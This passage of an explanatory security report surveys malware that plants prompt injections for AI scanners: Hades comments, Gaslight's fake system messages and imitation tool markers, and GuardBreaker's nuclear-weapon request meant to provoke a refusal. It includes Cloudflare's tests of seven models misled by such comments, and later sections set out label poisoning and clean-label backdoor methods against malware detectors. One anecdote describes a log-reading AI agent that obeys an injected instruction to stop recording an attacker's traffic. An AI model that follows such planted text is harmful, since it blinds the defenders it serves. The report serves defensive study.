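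Nobody has firmly attributed the June packages. Zscaler links the campaign's earlier waves with high confidence to a group called TeamPCP. But on 12 May the group published the complete code under an open licence and announced a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. Since then, similar code has been poor evidence of common authorship.

No security product is known to have let a Hades package through because of the comment. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that one user of the social network X gave the file to Anthropic's Fable, a general-purpose model, and the chat paused. This is an anecdote about a chat model, and the pause does not mean that the model classified the file as safe.

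There is also no good evidence that AI scanners resist such text. Socket published its AI scanner's correct analysis of one package in the campaign, and a reader commenting on Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) asked whether the scanner had withstood the comment in the JavaScript file. This example can't answer the question, because that package did not contain the file but searched for it elsewhere on the computer.

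macOS.Gaslight is a program for Apple computers that steals browser data and stored passwords and gives its operator remote control. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and an Apple security update drew attention to it in early June. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, counts 38 fake system messages in it, about 3.5 kilobytes in all. They report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. They also imitate the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate the file from its own instructions, so that a model might take them for messages from the tool. SentinelLABS thinks the attacker wanted the model to abort, shorten or refuse the analysis.

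SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity, but the evidence it gives is indirect. Apple detects the file under a rule from a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea, and a related sample also triggers a second such rule. SentinelLABS does not name any victim or any analysis tool that the messages misled. VirusTotal's static engines, which examine a file without running it, still missed the program when SentinelLABS wrote about it. This does not show that the messages worked, because a conventional engine would not follow them.

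The clearest use in a targeted attack is GuardBreaker, ESET's name for a script comment containing a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that brings in further malware and that, according to ESET, only this group uses. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) adds that the group usually targets transport and energy, and has handed targets over to Sandworm, which has links to Russian military intelligence. The article calls the attackers "Russian state hackers", a stronger claim than ESET's "Russia-aligned".

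ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The inference is reasonable, because the group's malware checked for established analysis tools such as Wireshark in other recent attacks. But ESET does not report that the comment stopped any product from reading the rest of the malware, or even that the target had a product that could be stopped this way.

In the one story of a working defence obeying an attacker, the company has no name. Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director in France, told Clubic of a business whose AI agents read its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests. The agent stopped recording traffic from their address, and a later message told it to resume. If the account is accurate, this did more damage than anyone has shown for the four malware cases. It is second-hand, though,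 and concerns logs rather than malware files. (An attacker might also poison the reference material that some intrusion detection systems consult.)

### What misleading comments did to seven models

The best measurements come from Cloudflare (2026). The company lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its global network. In March 2026, its threat researchers were investigating a surge of Workers scripts that relayed other traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI systems, stating in several languages that the code was safe. The researchers then tested how such notices affect language models.

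Their first trial used excerpts of about 1,500 words with the notices in a block at the top. For most of the cheaper models, heavy use of the notices made detection more likely. The second, more realistic trial used 100 complete scripts that the researchers had confirmed to be malicious or abusive. They scattered different numbers of comments through the scripts and asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls, or about 26 for each script and model.

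Cloudflare does not name the models, but it separates flagship "frontier" models from faster, cheaper ones. Adding 20 comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Another cheaper model flagged 91% of the scripts when each had 1,000 comments, because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. A third model's detection rate was below its baseline at every number of comments and differed little between a few comments and a thousand.

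Small numbers of misleading comments had little effect on one frontier model, and with 1,000 comments its detection rate rose from 67% to 76%. But even without any deception, it did no better than the cheaper model that 20 comments had fooled. A model's resistance to prompt injection is therefore a poor measure of how much malware it finds.

The seven models' average detection rate was 67.3% without added comments. It fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file and rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few discreet claims can mislead a model, but a large number of them reveal the attack.

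File size affected detection more than the comments did. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments. Large scripts often bundle legitimate libraries, and a few malicious lines may fall beyond the input limit. Cloudflare found that even when the whole script fits, the surrounding code makes those lines hard to pick out. Padding defeats older classifiers in a similar way, and *TRIAGE-CPG* also reports a drop in detection on large programs.

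Script size may also explain some of the lower detection rate in the under-1% group. Twenty comments are a smaller share of a large script than of a small one, so the scripts in that group were probably larger on average. The fall from 90% to 67% is better evidence that the comments themselves had an effect, because Cloudflare compared the model with its own baseline.

The language of the comments also affected the results, but differently for each model. Russian comments raised one cheaper model's detection rate by 14 percentage points, and two frontier models treated Chinese and Arabic comments as more suspicious than English ones. Some models treated scripts with Estonian comments as more trustworthy. These differences could cause false alarms on harmless code by Russian or Chinese programmers, but the experiment could not measure this because all 100 scripts were malicious or abusive.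 For the same reason, the 99% figure does not establish that a model can tell a fraudulent notice from an innocent one.

### How common the practice is

Fetterman's review, published on 8 October 2026, covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, which Talos sorts into four families. The first, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its opening comment tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file and describes a harmless calculation that the script does not contain. FRUITSHELL seems to predate Skynet, which Check Point presented as the first attempt of this kind.

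Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks. That text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed real-world use. People can copy a comment without understanding the model it targets, so the practice can spread among those who could not have invented it themselves.

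In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That rate is attractive to an attacker who only has to add a line of text, provided that the text does not itself raise an alarm. Fetterman argues that the text can always raise one, because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it.

The 84 samples can't be turned into a rate, because Talos went looking for them. Files in a public collection may also never have reached a victim. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' computers. Most of the rest were research code, security tests, or ordinary malware that used an AI company's name. But the study did not count prompt injection separately, and its customer data ended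 in June 2025, before Hades, Gaslight and GuardBreaker. It gives reason to doubt that many of Talos's samples were used in attacks, but it doesn't estimate how many were.

### Limiting what the text can do

Fetterman mainly advises building analysis tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Zscaler similarly recommends keeping the scanner's own instructions where a package cannot alter them. SentinelLABS goes further and tells developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely.

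Deleting comments before the model reads a script would have removed the misleading text in Hades and GuardBreaker, but not in Skynet or Gaslight, where it was part of a compiled program. Deleting all readable text would also remove useful evidence, such as the web addresses that malware contacts. Marking the sample as untrusted keeps that evidence, but an attacker might try to escape the marked area with imitation markers like Gaslight's. Developers can make that harder, for example by choosing unpredictable markers for each file, though the model may still follow an instruction even when it is correctly marked as untrusted.

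A conventional program can also search for text meant to mislead language models before any such model reads the file. Ordinary software has little reason to tell an AI system not to inspect it. A match should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic block, because security researchers' files contain such passages too.

Treating a refusal as a warning is simpler, because it requires no change to the model. Zscaler advises that scanners escalate any file they decline to analyse and never clear it. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese report on ESET's post, relays similar advice that missing output should trigger further checks. It also recommends that companies find out what their tool inspects, where it sits in the decision process, and what happens when it refuses or cannot finish.

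The same rule would deal with much of the input-limit problem if tools recorded how much of each file the model had received. A benign verdict on the first tenth of a script would then count as incomplete. The rule would create extra work, and ESET warns that attackers could deliberately steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. It therefore makes sense to send refused files through another automatic check first, such as running them in an isolated environment, and to give analysts only those that remain unclear.

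ESET considers it most important that no single language model be allowed to decide whether code is safe. Juraj Janosik, its head of AI, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. Such layers help against Hades because they do not follow instructions written in a comment. Socket points out that the comment in Hades does not defeat pattern-matching rules, tests for scrambled data, programs that parse the code, or rules based on behaviour.

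A second language model is a weaker safeguard, because Cloudflare's seven models as a group did badly on large scripts. Watching what a large script does when it runs could reveal behaviour that both models missed.

Check Point describes set-ups in which a model that analyses malware can run commands on the analyst's computer. ESET warns that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to outside tools, such as those that unpack compressed malware, to spread or run the malware. Checking the agent's verdict afterwards would be too late to prevent this, so the agent needs an isolated machine and permission to use only the tools that the analysis requires.

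## Corrupting the labels that detectors learn from

An outsider who wants to poison training data can often change the labels more easily than any other part. Košťál and Jureček showed how much wrong labels can matter by training a detector on altered malware marked as benign, but they assigned those labels themselves. A real attacker has to get somebody else to assign them, which usually means fooling antivirus engines for programs and can be as simple as clicking "not spam" for mail.

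### How seventy verdicts become one label

Dataset builders commonly turn verdicts into a label by counting. Suppose n engines scan a file, and let vᵢ be 1 if engine i flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The number of detections is

c = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

The builder chooses an upper threshold k and a lower threshold b. Files with c ≥ k are labeled malicious, files with c ≤ b are labeled benign, and the rest are discarded. The original EMBER used k = 41 and b = 0. Other builders set k much lower, commonly at about 10 according to *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

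The thresholds also determine how many engines an attacker has to fool. If k is 10 and b is 0, the attacker needs ten wrong verdicts to get a clean program labeled malicious. To get malware labeled benign, the attacker has to fool every engine that would otherwise have flagged it, which can be 50 or more for well-known malware.

A count of detections is more trustworthy when the engines make their mistakes independently, but a dataset builder can't tell from the count whether they do. Suppose each of 70 engines wrongly flags 1% of clean files, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that five or more engines flag the same clean file is then about 0.07%. If four of the engines copy a fifth, every mistake by the fifth produces five detections, so the chance rises to at least 1%, roughly 14 times as high.

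Reuters reported in 2015 that security companies had licensed each other's antivirus engines, swapped malware samples and sent suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal. A product built on a licensed engine tends to repeat the original's mistakes, and companies that exchange samples can also pass on wrong labels.

Verdicts also change over time, as engines start detecting malware they had missed and withdraw false alarms. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 measurement study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that false detections become much rarer above five detections and that, within a certain range of thresholds, short-lived changes in verdicts rarely alter the label. A threshold in that range filters out the engines' random errors, but it is much less effective against an error that several engines have copied or that an attacker has planted in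 ten of them at once.

EMBER2024 counts only engines without known ties to each other. This partly solves the problem, but the dataset's builder has to know which companies share data, and companies don't always disclose it.

### Ten harmless files

Around the start of 2010, Kaspersky tried to show that its competitors were copying its verdicts. *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of Kaspersky's rival ESET, describes the experiment. Kaspersky made 20 harmless programs, created fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. The other ten presumably served as a comparison. After ten days, up to 14 other vendors also detected files that Kaspersky had falsely marked. According to Reuters, senior Kaspersky analyst Magnus Kalkuhl told journalists in Moscow in January 2010 that other companies had declared all ten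 falsely marked files dangerous.

Fourteen is a maximum. WeLiveSecurity adds that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files, so they were evidently not importing every Kaspersky verdict automatically. ESET reported that it had flagged none, though it had an interest in saying so.

An earlier test produced a larger number from a single file. Kalkuhl (2010) recounts that a German computer magazine created a clean program, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. (KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, credits the magazine with the ten files too, but Kalkuhl describes the magazine's test as a separate one.)

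Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small modifications and told it explicitly that they were harmless. The laboratory soon replied that seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of the products did. The first seven can't have copied Dr.Web, which never flagged the files. Perhaps their engines flagged altered programs in general. The later spread fits copying, though some engines may have reacted to the same modifications independently.

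Kaspersky made the same kind of mistake itself. In March 2010, another antivirus company, Panda Security, published a harmless program so that customers could test their connection to its servers, which it had deliberately set to report the file as malicious. Kaspersky's product began to flag the file too, but Kaspersky had removed the detection by 3 June, according to Panda's post *Automated false positives* (2010). In a comment on the post, a former ESET employee recalled that Kaspersky once flagged a harmless packer as a worm and every other vendor followed within a day or two. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how quickly an honest mistake might spread.

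Reviewers' testing methods gave antivirus vendors a reason to copy one another's verdicts. Kaspersky's Securelist post *On the way to better testing* explains that a product looks worse when it correctly passes a file that several other scanners wrongly flag. Testers sometimes scanned hundreds of thousands of files and could verify only some of them, so a vendor could gain by agreeing with other scanners' mistakes. Kalkuhl and Harley, writing jointly for Kaspersky and ESET, recommended testing with smaller sets of properly checked samples and observing how products deal with running programs.

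Some readers who commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article defended copying. They pointed out that no company can analyze every new sample, so it makes sense to accept a competent rival's work and concentrate on files that nobody has examined. This is a reasonable way to protect customers, but it undermines labels based on how many companies flag a file, because companies that divide the work have not each checked every file.

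These tests show that false verdicts spread between companies around 2010, but they cover barely more than a dozen files, too few to estimate how often this happened, let alone how often it happens today. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on filtering out false alarms.

### Doctored files and an accusation of sabotage

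In the same August 2015 Reuters report, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees made the much more serious charge that the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files as malicious. They said this had gone on intermittently for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, and that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were imitating his software.

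In one reported technique, engineers took an important, widely used program, inserted malicious code so that it looked infected, and sent the altered copy anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival engines would flag the copy and, if it looked enough like the original, might flag the original too.

Someone was certainly altering good files to look malicious. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's product had quarantined printer software. He took about six hours to work out that someone had added malicious code to a legitimate file, Microsoft had classified the result as malicious, and its product had then caught the ordinary printer code because it looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of these altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers in versions for different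 languages. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, the last in early 2013.

Kaspersky denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors. It told Reuters that it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS", according to KrebsOnSecurity. Sharov, though a competitor, doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies. He also questioned the timing of the accusation, which came as relations between the United States and Russia were deteriorating.

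There is strong evidence that the doctored files existed, since Microsoft, Avast and AVG each described finding bad samples and Kaspersky reported a similar attack on itself. The accusation against Kaspersky is much weaker because it rests on two anonymous people who would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company with the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer had suspected that well-equipped malware writers were having fun at the industry's expense. Kaspersky had complained publicly about copying, so it had a possible motive, but that doesn't show that it carried out the attacks.

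Whoever was responsible, the printer incident shows how a bad label can do damage. The product applied an altered copy's label to the original because the two looked alike. It is unclear from Batchelder's account whether a trained model or a hand-written rule linked the two, so this is not a confirmed case of poisoned training. But a trained model can make the same link, and recent laboratory attacks depend on it.

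### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research nonprofit MITRE, classes its entry "VirusTotal Poisoning" as a real incident rather than an exercise. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text, the same compilation time, and 74% to 98% of their code in common. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program that automatically rewrites code to produce mutated versions of a single ransomware file. Most of these versions would not run, but several vendors still classified them as the original ransomware.

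This is good evidence that somebody mass-produced the files and that vendors labeled them malicious, though it reveals little about the motive. The broken files are compatible with poisoning, because someone hoping to corrupt training data would not need files that run. But automatic rewriting often breaks programs, so a person looking for a version that engines would miss, or a student trying out the tool, could also have produced them. The entry lists the actor as unknown.

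The evidence of an effect is even weaker. MITRE states that the mutated files poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to identify the family, but it names no model and reports no errors. It is also unclear how such labels would affect a detector. Broken copies of ransomware are harmless, but training on many of them might help a model recognize later variants. It might also teach the model to treat scrambled code as a sign of ransomware, which would cause false alarms. The entry lists no references that could resolve this. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), from a database of flaws in AI systems, repeats the account and credits the same McAfee team, so it adds no independent confirmation.

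### Labels from people's inboxes

Mail filters learn partly from the messages users receive and how users sort them, so anyone can try to influence a filter's training by sending mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how effective such an attack could be against SpamBayes, a free filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then.

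SpamBayes gives each word a score. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the basic score is

s / (s + h).

A word score near 1 suggests spam. A word that appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam, the word then appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.68. The filter moderates the scores of rare words and combines up to 150 of the most informative words in each message into an overall score. It marks the message as spam if the overall score is above 0.9, passes it if the score is 0.15 or lower, and otherwise reports that it is unsure.

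The attacker's messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so legitimate mail looked like spam to a filter trained on them. When 101 attack messages (1%) in a training set of 10,000 used the 90,000 most common words from online newsgroups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user who had to search the spam folder for a third of their real mail would probably turn the filter off, and the attacker's advertisements would then get through.

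The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were extremely long. At 2%, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so at 1% they would have contained about three times as many. Excluding enormous messages from training would have removed them.

In a narrower attack, the attackers tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending 300 messages containing words they guessed would appear in it. When they guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target messages.

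All these attack messages were spam and were labeled as spam, which makes these clean-label attacks. Spammers targeting Gmail have attacked the labels themselves. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning*, from experience at Google, that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary in their favor. Google recorded at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

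This incident has the clearest evidence of intent of those described so far. The evidence comes from the company under attack, and people have little other reason to report so much spam as legitimate. Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts worked. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a sender-reputation system, so even an attack that changed one classifier might not have let much more spam through.

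### AndroVenom: making good apps look bad

The printer incident suggested that a false label on a copy can damage the original. Lan and colleagues built AndroVenom, a deliberate version of this attack on trained Android malware detectors. It adds a tiny file that antivirus engines already know as malicious to a legitimate app. The app never runs the file, so its behavior doesn't change. The engines flag the package because it does contain a known malicious file. A dataset builder who trusts the engines' verdicts then labels a harmless app as malware.

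The attackers put the added file in a part of the package that many feature extractors ignore. The modified app therefore appears to have the same features as the original, but it has a malicious label.

Lan and colleagues tested the labeling step on VirusTotal with 160 altered apps. The service flagged all of them, with an average of 13 detections from 62 engines. They also submitted 20,284 apps unpacked and repackaged without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any. This control shows convincingly that the engines were reacting to the added file and not to the repackaging. A dataset builder whose threshold is 10 detections would label an app with 13 as malicious, but one using EMBER's rule would discard the altered apps, so the attack would fail.

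To avoid contaminating VirusTotal further, Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack on about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and used 80% for training. They relabeled randomly chosen benign apps as malicious, which raises the model's scores for similar apps. The defender then has to raise the detection threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, so more malware goes undetected.

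The table shows the percentage of malware detected at that false-positive rate. Drebin features record permissions, system functions and network addresses. MaMaDroid features describe the order in which an app calls functions, and MalScan features describe which functions call one another. A random forest combines the votes of a set of decision trees.

| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
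|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

With 1% poison, detection in Lan and colleagues' experiments fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, in every case less than the standard deviation between repeated runs. When they allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, no model lost more than two points. They describe the result at 1% poison as denial of service, meaning that the detector becomes unusable, which overstates it. With only 800 training apps, eight mislabeled ones lowered detection by 5 to 20 points, but the results of those runs varied even more. The neural network does become useless at 5% poison, while the decision trees still detect most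 malware at 20%.

AndroVenom can also target a chosen app. The attacker submits several slightly altered copies of the app and gets them labeled malicious, so that the original resembles examples labeled malicious. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok with five variants, about 0.015% of the training set, which they made by changing feature values rather than building real apps. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the neural network classified the genuine TikTok app as malicious in 80% of repeated training runs, and the other four models did so in every run. Detection of actual malware barely changed.

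At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Five variants succeeded in 90% of runs with MaMaDroid features and 80% with MalScan features, but never against the decision trees, where the attack needed 500 variants to succeed every time. Against the linear model, it failed even with 1,000. The stricter setting is closer to practice because vendors need very low false-positive rates.

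TikTok was also the only target. A vendor would probably keep such a popular app on a list of known good software, and Lan and colleagues note that it could recognize the original by its digital signature, which an altered copy loses. The attack is a greater threat to a small developer whose app is on no such list.

### Bi-Iocane: the gap between engines and learned detectors

AndroVenom needs a part of the file that the engines scan and the trained detector ignores, and it can only make good software look bad. Bi-Iocane, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, needs no such blind spot and works in both directions. (This is a different group from Yang, Lie and Papernot, who tested drift detectors.)

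Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, short patterns that match known malware. A trained classifier usually summarizes much more of the file, so a few changed bytes hardly affect its features. Write g(x) for the label that the engines' verdicts give to a program x, and φ(x) for its features. The attacker looks for an altered version x′ such that

g(x′) ≠ g(x), while φ(x′) ≈ φ(x).

A model that trains on x′ learns the wrong label for features almost identical to those of x. It is then likely to misclassify x, which the attacker has not changed. The attacker strengthens the effect by adding many slightly different copies of x′.

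Bi-Iocane hides malware by finding and overwriting the few bytes on which an engine's verdict depends, and it gets clean software flagged as malicious by copying such bytes into it from malware. It needs only the engines' verdicts, not knowledge of the model that will later train on them. The attacker needs the altered files only as training examples, so they don't have to run, which removes one of the hardest constraints on evasion.

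Yang and colleagues first tried this on 13 engines separately. Overwriting bytes turned a malicious verdict into a benign one in 90.96% of attempts on average, ranging from 82.75% for Microsoft Defender to 99.26% for Vba32. It changed fewer than one byte in 10,000. Turning benign verdicts malicious worked on 10 of the engines, in 85.96% of attempts on average. The search found no effective pattern for the other three, ESET, F-Prot and Avira, so the average across all 13 would be about 66%.

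They then combined the 13 engines into a small imitation of VirusTotal, which counted a file as benign only if every engine passed it. An attacker who wants to hide malware therefore needs all 13 engines to miss it, while one who wants to defame clean software needs only a single detection.

Yang and colleagues trained eight detectors on about 169,000 Windows programs. The detectors included an EMBER-style model, networks that read raw bytes, and networks that treat a program as an image. As targets, they chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that the unpoisoned detectors all classified correctly. The attack success rate is the share of these 60 unmodified programs that a poisoned detector misclassified, averaged over the eight detectors.

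| Poisoned files per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 92.08% |

The main result is 92.08% success with 0.06% poison, but the 0.06% counts only the poison for one target. The training set contained the poison for all 60 targets at once, 3.71% in total, which is a large share for this field. Yang and colleagues also attacked two files individually, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus. With 100 poisoned files for a single target, all eight detectors misclassified it. So 0.06% can be enough by itself, but the evidence for this is limited to two files.

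At the highest poisoning rate, hiding malware succeeded more often (96.66%) than making benign programs look malicious (87.50%). Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the patterns needed to trigger many engines change the program more, moving it further from the original. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack, because the detectors' average score on clean test files, on the same combined measure as before, was 97.43% before poisoning and stayed at or above 97.28% in all settings. Six existing defenses helped little.

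For a vendor with 100 million training files, 0.06% would mean 60,000 near-copies for each target. But the attack's success probably depends on the ratio of poisoned copies to correctly labeled files close to the target, so the overall share may be the wrong measure. An obscure program with few similar files might need only a hundred copies, whatever the size of the training set. WannaCry has many known variants and would presumably need far more.

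The experiments described so far took place in a laboratory, with a labeling rule that Yang and colleagues had designed. They also submitted 30 altered benign programs and 30 altered pieces of malware to VirusTotal. Average detections of the benign programs rose from 0 to 25.90, well above the threshold of about 10, so many dataset builders would label these harmless files malicious. Average detections of the malware fell from 52.40 to 29.43, but the same builders would still correctly label the files malicious. The first step of the defamation attack therefore worked on the real service, but that of the hiding attack did not.

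The thresholds explain most of the difference. An attacker who wants to get a harmless program labeled as malware needs to fool only ten or so engines. Hiding malware requires fooling almost all of them, and Yang and colleagues had studied only 13 of more than 70. EMBER's stricter rule would have given some protection against both attacks, because a file with 26 or 29 detections falls between its thresholds and is left out of the training set.

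The VirusTotal figures are also evidence that the engines are not independent. Yang and colleagues had working patterns for only 10 engines, yet about 26 flagged the altered benign programs. They had found the decisive bytes for at most 13 engines, yet about 23 fewer engines detected the malware. At least ten other engines must have changed their verdicts in each case. Some vendors may license the same technology or copy one another, and others may have developed similar signatures because they studied the same malware.

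Yang and colleagues estimate that changing the decisive bytes for about 70 engines would still alter only a tiny part of a file, so hiding it from all of them might be feasible. But they got this estimate by multiplying an average from 13 engines by the total number of engines, and it assumes that changes made to evade one engine would not trigger another. VirusTotal's query limits prevented a full test. Those limits would also slow an attacker, though one with many accounts or local copies of the engines could get around some of them.

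Neither AndroVenom nor Bi-Iocane followed its files from VirusTotal into a company's product. Lan and colleagues say they do not assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions. People who build datasets or detectors from other companies' verdicts are the most exposed. A vendor that rescans files later, removes near-duplicates or runs doubtful programs before labeling them would be harder to poison.

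## Planting chosen files in a malware detector's training set

An attacker can also poison a malware detector by planting harmless, correctly labeled files that contain a backdoor trigger.

### How a shared pattern becomes a sign of safety

Suppose a training set holds 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious programs, and a certain combination of header values appears in none of them. An attacker submits 6,000 harmless programs with that combination, and a vendor adds them to the training set. Every training file with the combination is now benign, so a model can treat it as strong evidence of safety without making any errors on its training data. If the attacker then gives malware the same combination, this evidence may outweigh everything about the file that looks malicious.

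Severi and colleagues state what a successful backdoor has to do. Let F be the detector trained on clean data and F* the one trained on poisoned data. Let x be any ordinary file, and x′ a piece of malware with the trigger added ("marked" malware). The attacker wants

F*(x) = F(x), F(x′) = malicious, and F*(x′) = benign.

The poisoned detector has to classify ordinary files as before, or the vendor may notice that something is wrong. It also has to pass marked malware that a clean detector would have caught. If a clean detector would also have passed it, the trigger is an evasion attack that works without the planted files.

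The detector may not learn the pattern. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAMP* that correctly labeled poison keeps its ordinary benign features, so a detector can classify it correctly with little need for the trigger. Severi and colleagues explain that the planted files form a dense cluster, which makes the detector more likely to treat that region of the feature space as benign. Other files nearby can have the opposite effect, as can the features that the attacker leaves unchanged. The attack is more likely to succeed when there are more planted files, when there are fewer other files in the region, or when the detector already had low confidence there.

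### Measuring each feature's pull

To find such regions, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. It borrows an idea from game theory and divides a prediction among the features as if they were players sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. For a file with M features,

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is a baseline and each other φ is one feature's contribution. A positive value pushes the file towards malicious and a negative one towards benign. The probability of malware is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

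For example, if the baseline is 0 and a program's missing signature adds 1.2, its imports add 0.8 and its timestamp subtracts 0.5, the score is 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of malware. If poisoning has trained the model to subtract 4 whenever the trigger is present, adding the trigger to this program lowers the score to −2.5 and the probability to about 8%.

Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how useful it would be in a trigger. The plain sum shows which class the feature pushes the model toward overall, while the sum of absolute values shows how much it affects the model in either direction. A feature that adds 2 for half the files and subtracts 2 for the other half has a plain sum of zero but a large influence.

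The attacker must also choose a value for each feature. Severi and colleagues used only values that occurred in their data, since an invented one might not be possible in a real program. If a value is rare, few other training files share it, so there is little evidence to contradict the planted files. Another option is a fairly common value that pushes the model only weakly towards either class.

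If the attacker makes these choices separately for each feature, the trigger is effective but unusual. Once it included three or four features, no existing file in the data had the same combination. The attacker can instead build the trigger from values that already occur together in legitimate programs. With this method, hundreds or thousands of existing files matched triggers of up to 32 features. This makes the planted files harder to pick out, but the trigger is often weaker.

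Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured this trade-off on data from the 2018 edition of EMBER, using a 1% poisoning rate and randomly chosen benign files. They counted an attack as successful when the poisoned model passed malware carrying the trigger that the clean model had detected. Triggers made of rare values had a 77.7% success rate, but a standard anomaly detector found every planted file. Blending triggers had a 46.9% success rate, and the same detector found fewer than one in a thousand planted files.

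### When the attacker can change any feature

Severi and colleagues began with an attacker who knew the model and training data and could change any feature. They counted only malware that the clean detector caught, so detection of malware carrying the trigger started at 100%. Against EMBER's LightGBM model, which uses decision trees, a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351 and a poisoning rate of 1% cut detection to 2.8%. With 1,500 poisoned files, a quarter as many, the detector still caught 30.9%, but a 16-feature trigger cut that to 2.5%.

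The vendor would have had little warning, because overall accuracy hardly changed. With the 8-feature trigger and 1% poison, the false-positive rate rose from 1.12% to 1.16%, or about 40 more false alarms among EMBER's 100,000 benign test files.

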